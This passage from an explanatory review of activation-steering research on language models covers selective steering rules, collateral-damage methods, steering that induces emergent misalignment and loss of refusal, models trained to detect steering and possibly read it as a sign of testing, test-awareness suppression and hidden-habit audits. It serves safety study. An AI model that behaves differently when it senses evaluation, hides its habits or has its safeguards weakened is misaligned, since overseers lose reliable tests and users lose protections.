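| Component before | Uniform | Target | Mirror, α = 1 |
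|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| −1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

Uniform steering pushes the last token far beyond the normal range, although it needed no correction. The other two rules can also overshoot at strengths much higher than in this example, which Herbster and colleagues often used. At α = 4, the mirror rule puts a token seven times as far past the boundary as it originally fell short.

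These are the judge's scores out of 100 for Qwen3.6-27B at each method's best setting. The third test used a system prompt instructing the model to be abusive.

| Condition | Honesty | Compassion | Non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 94 | 83 | 92 |
| Bad system prompt, no steering | 31 | 20 | 21 |
| Uniform steering | 80 | 71 | 86 |
| Target | 66 | 77 | 92 |
| Mirror | 54 | 78 | 93 |

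Coherence was between 92 and 95 in every steered condition because Herbster and colleagues only accepted settings that kept it high. The selective rules stayed coherent over the whole range of strengths, whereas uniform steering broke down at the upper end. They also kept MMLU accuracy within about 2.5 points of the unsteered model's. However, the bad prompt lowered honesty by 63 points, of which the mirror rule recovered only 23, while uniform steering recovered 49. Some of the reduction in side effects may simply come from steering less.

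The target rule can reduce accuracy more than uniform steering does. In Llama, honesty steering with the target rule lowered MMLU accuracy from 82.2 to 65.8 per cent, compared with a drop of roughly 13 points under uniform steering. Ordinary exam questions fell near or below Llama's honesty boundary, so the rule moved many tokens that needed no correction. The mirror rule moves tokens near the boundary only slightly, which limited the drop and kept accuracy at 78.9 per cent. In Qwen, the target rule lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Developers should therefore check which side of a threshold neutral text falls on before using it.

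A high coherence score doesn't guarantee a useful answer. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama away from toxicity with a uniform vector at α = 3, the judge rated the text 90.5 for coherence. When they steered at the same strength three layers higher and tested the model on ordinary requests, its answers won only 6 per cent of comparisons with the unsteered model's. With the mirror rule, they won about half.

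### Reducing collateral damage

A steering vector can change other features besides its target at every token it touches, even the tokens that need steering. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to choose the change that disturbs other features least. They rescale the stream h and the target direction d to length 1 and look for a new stream x that also has length 1 and has a chosen cosine with d. Among all such vectors, they want the one with the smallest

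(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ sets the penalty for a change in each direction. Ideally it would average over all features other than the target, but nobody has a complete list of those. Nguyen and colleagues estimate it from the residual stream on ordinary text, so the penalty is larger in directions where the stream is usually large.

For example, let h = (0, 0.8, 0.6) and d = (1, 0, 0), and suppose h must be changed so that its cosine with d is 0.6 while its length stays at 1. The first entry must then be 0.6, and the other two must have a combined length of 0.8. The simplest solution shrinks those two in proportion and gives (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). But if changing the second entry does nine times as much damage as changing the third by the same amount, the best solution changes the second entry less and is about (0.6, 0.73, 0.32). This reduces the damage outside the target direction from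 0.24 to 0.12.

Slerp, an established method, rotates the residual stream towards the target without changing its length, which shrinks the stream's other components in proportion. The new method, COAST, starts from the Slerp solution and improves it in small steps. Nguyen and colleagues compared COAST with Slerp, activation addition, Angular Steering (which rotates the stream in a fixed plane) and no steering. They steered the tendency of four models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to refuse requests and measured the models' accuracy on six short benchmarks.

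At equal steering success, COAST's accuracy was up to 20 per cent higher than that of activation addition. Its success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than Angular Steering's. The averages over all strengths, in per cent, show a much smaller difference from Slerp:

| Model | Success, Slerp | Success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
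| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

Most of the benefit over activation addition seems to come from rotating the stream at constant length, which keeps later branches from losing relative weight. Slerp also does this, and the cost matrix adds little more, at least with this estimate of it. Nguyen and colleagues also found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their damage measure and accuracy. But the points they compared differ in steering strength, and stronger steering would raise the damage and lower the accuracy even if Σ were a poor guide to which features matter.

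### When a narrow vector has broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call **emergent misalignment**. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that a steering vector can produce the same effect in a model that has not been fine-tuned. Their vectors represent the average change that such fine-tuning causes in the residual stream.

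Without steering, Qwen3.5-27B gave no coherent harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests. With steering, the share of such answers rose to 23 and 35 per cent, compared with 20 and 29 per cent in the fine-tuned model. Steering also produced a higher share than fine-tuning in five other models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Vectors from fine-tuning on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports all increased the share of harmful answers.

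Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not have a comparable effect, so the result doesn't mean that steering in general makes models misaligned. The effect depended strongly on which layers were steered and was greatest at a moderate strength. At high strength, the share of harmful outputs fell back to zero, but only because the text had become incoherent.

"Misalignment" may be too broad a term here. In earlier work on fine-tuning, researchers found models that gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions about subjects such as power and social views, while still refusing directly harmful requests. Cao and colleagues mainly measured whether models comply with harmful requests. Their results show a loss of refusal across many subjects, which is serious but narrower than a general change in the model's values.

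They recommend that safety tests cover the model together with any steering a developer plans to deploy, since testing the weights alone would miss this. Herbster and colleagues tested a possible remedy on a related problem, a Llama model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on risky financial advice. They steered it with an honesty vector from the original model. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 41 per cent to 24 with the target rule and 21 with the mirror rule. The steered model's honesty score, on a benchmark that pressures models to lie, rose above the original model's. Steering therefore restored honesty much better than it corrected the other misaligned behaviour, and nobody has yet shown that it works against misalignment caused by another steering vector.

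### Models that notice steering

Some safety tests steer a model to see how it behaves when an internal state changes, usually on the assumption that the model can't detect the steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) examined whether a model can learn to detect it. They made contrastive vectors for 500 concepts, such as "London", and added them at the last token of a prompt, about two thirds of the way up the network. The model had to report whether it had been steered and, if so, name the concept.

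Half of the training examples for this task contained a concept vector. Another quarter did too, but the prompt hinted at a different concept. The rest contained random noise or no vector, so that the model couldn't succeed by always reporting an injection. The table gives results for 121 new concepts, in per cent:

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after | Named the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
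| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8 | 94.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 86.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 |

After training, no model reported an injection when there had been none. Gemma detected almost no injections at strengths below α = 1, but more than 90 per cent at α = 2.

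The models had learned to recognise a family of directions, not interference in general. Gemma detected 91 per cent of vectors from logistic regression, which point in nearly the same direction as the contrastive ones, but only 1 per cent of vectors from principal component analysis, which don't. The layers above the injection gradually turn the different concept vectors towards one shared direction. The cosine between the change in the stream and that direction rose from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa added a prediction of the final change at the last layer, the model was as likely to report an injection as in a fully steered run. Adding the original vector there didn't have this effect.

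The training reduced Gemma's accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent. Because the training used a LoRA adapter, its effect can be scaled down. At a scale of 0.9, Gemma still detected every injection, and its GSM8K accuracy rose to 33.2 per cent.

Noticing the vector also didn't help the models resist it. On factual questions, Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards a particular wrong answer. The steering succeeded more often after the detection training in all five, and in Gemma the success rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent. Part of the increase arose because the untrained models often wrote garbled text at high strengths, which didn't count as the wrong answer, while the trained ones remained fluent.

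The low detection rates before training are reassuring for testers who use steering. The seven models needed dedicated training to detect it, and they did so only when asked. Fonseca Rivera and Africa note that Jack Lindsey's 2025 tests on Claude models, which had no such training, also found detection unreliable. If a future model did learn to detect steering, it could take the steering as a sign that it was being tested. The usual control, a random vector of the same length, wouldn't reveal this. Gemma ignored such vectors 94 per cent of the time, so the real vector could have a different effect from a random one because the model noticed the real one.

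### Who uses steering, and for what

Researchers studying model behaviour can use steering to test whether a direction found by correlation has a causal role. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) compared how six leading models respond to prompts that press them to drop their values or to reveal or hide their reasoning. Jalal-Kamali calls these prompts "steered", although most of the study did not involve changing activations. GPT-5 gave the answer but withheld its reasoning on 99 of 100 requests to explain it, and none of the other five models ever did this.

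Jalal-Kamali went on to study the residual stream only in Llama 3.3 70B. Before the model had written anything, a linear probe predicted with 87 per cent accuracy which way it would respond. Adding the probe's direction raised the rate of the behaviour from 0 to 86 per cent, and removing the direction cut the behaviour's natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same length had no effect. The removal result is more informative because it suggests that the model ordinarily relies on this direction, at least in part, whereas an added vector can force a behaviour that the model normally produces by other means.

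Developers have used steering in a similar way before releasing a model. Models increasingly recognise artificial test scenarios, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how researchers suppressed internal representations connected with this recognition and repeated some of the tests. Misaligned behaviour became moderately more common in some cases. The side effects described above make this result harder to interpret, because a vector that suppresses the recognition of tests may also disturb other things that keep the model well behaved.

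Steering can also help auditors find behaviour that a model conceals. AuditBench is a collection of models trained to have a hidden habit and to deny it, and an AI agent has to discover the habit. When Herbster and colleagues gave the agent their honesty vector with the target or mirror rule, it found 83 to 91 per cent of the habits in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 42 to 44 per cent without steering. The benchmark's own steering tool had reached only 35 to 39 per cent, slightly worse than no steering, so the result depends heavily on the vector and the rule.

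Steering requires access to the model's activations while it runs. Developers have that access to their own models, and anyone with enough hardware has it to models with published weights. People who reach a model only through a company's website or programming interface can't steer it this way unless the company offers steering as a feature. Jalal-Kamali could not apply the method to four of the six models for this reason. Steering itself has a negligible effect on speed, and Herbster and colleagues found no measurable slowdown in Llama 3.3 70B from any of their three methods. Access to activations also lets people weaken the safeguards that a developer has trained into a model.
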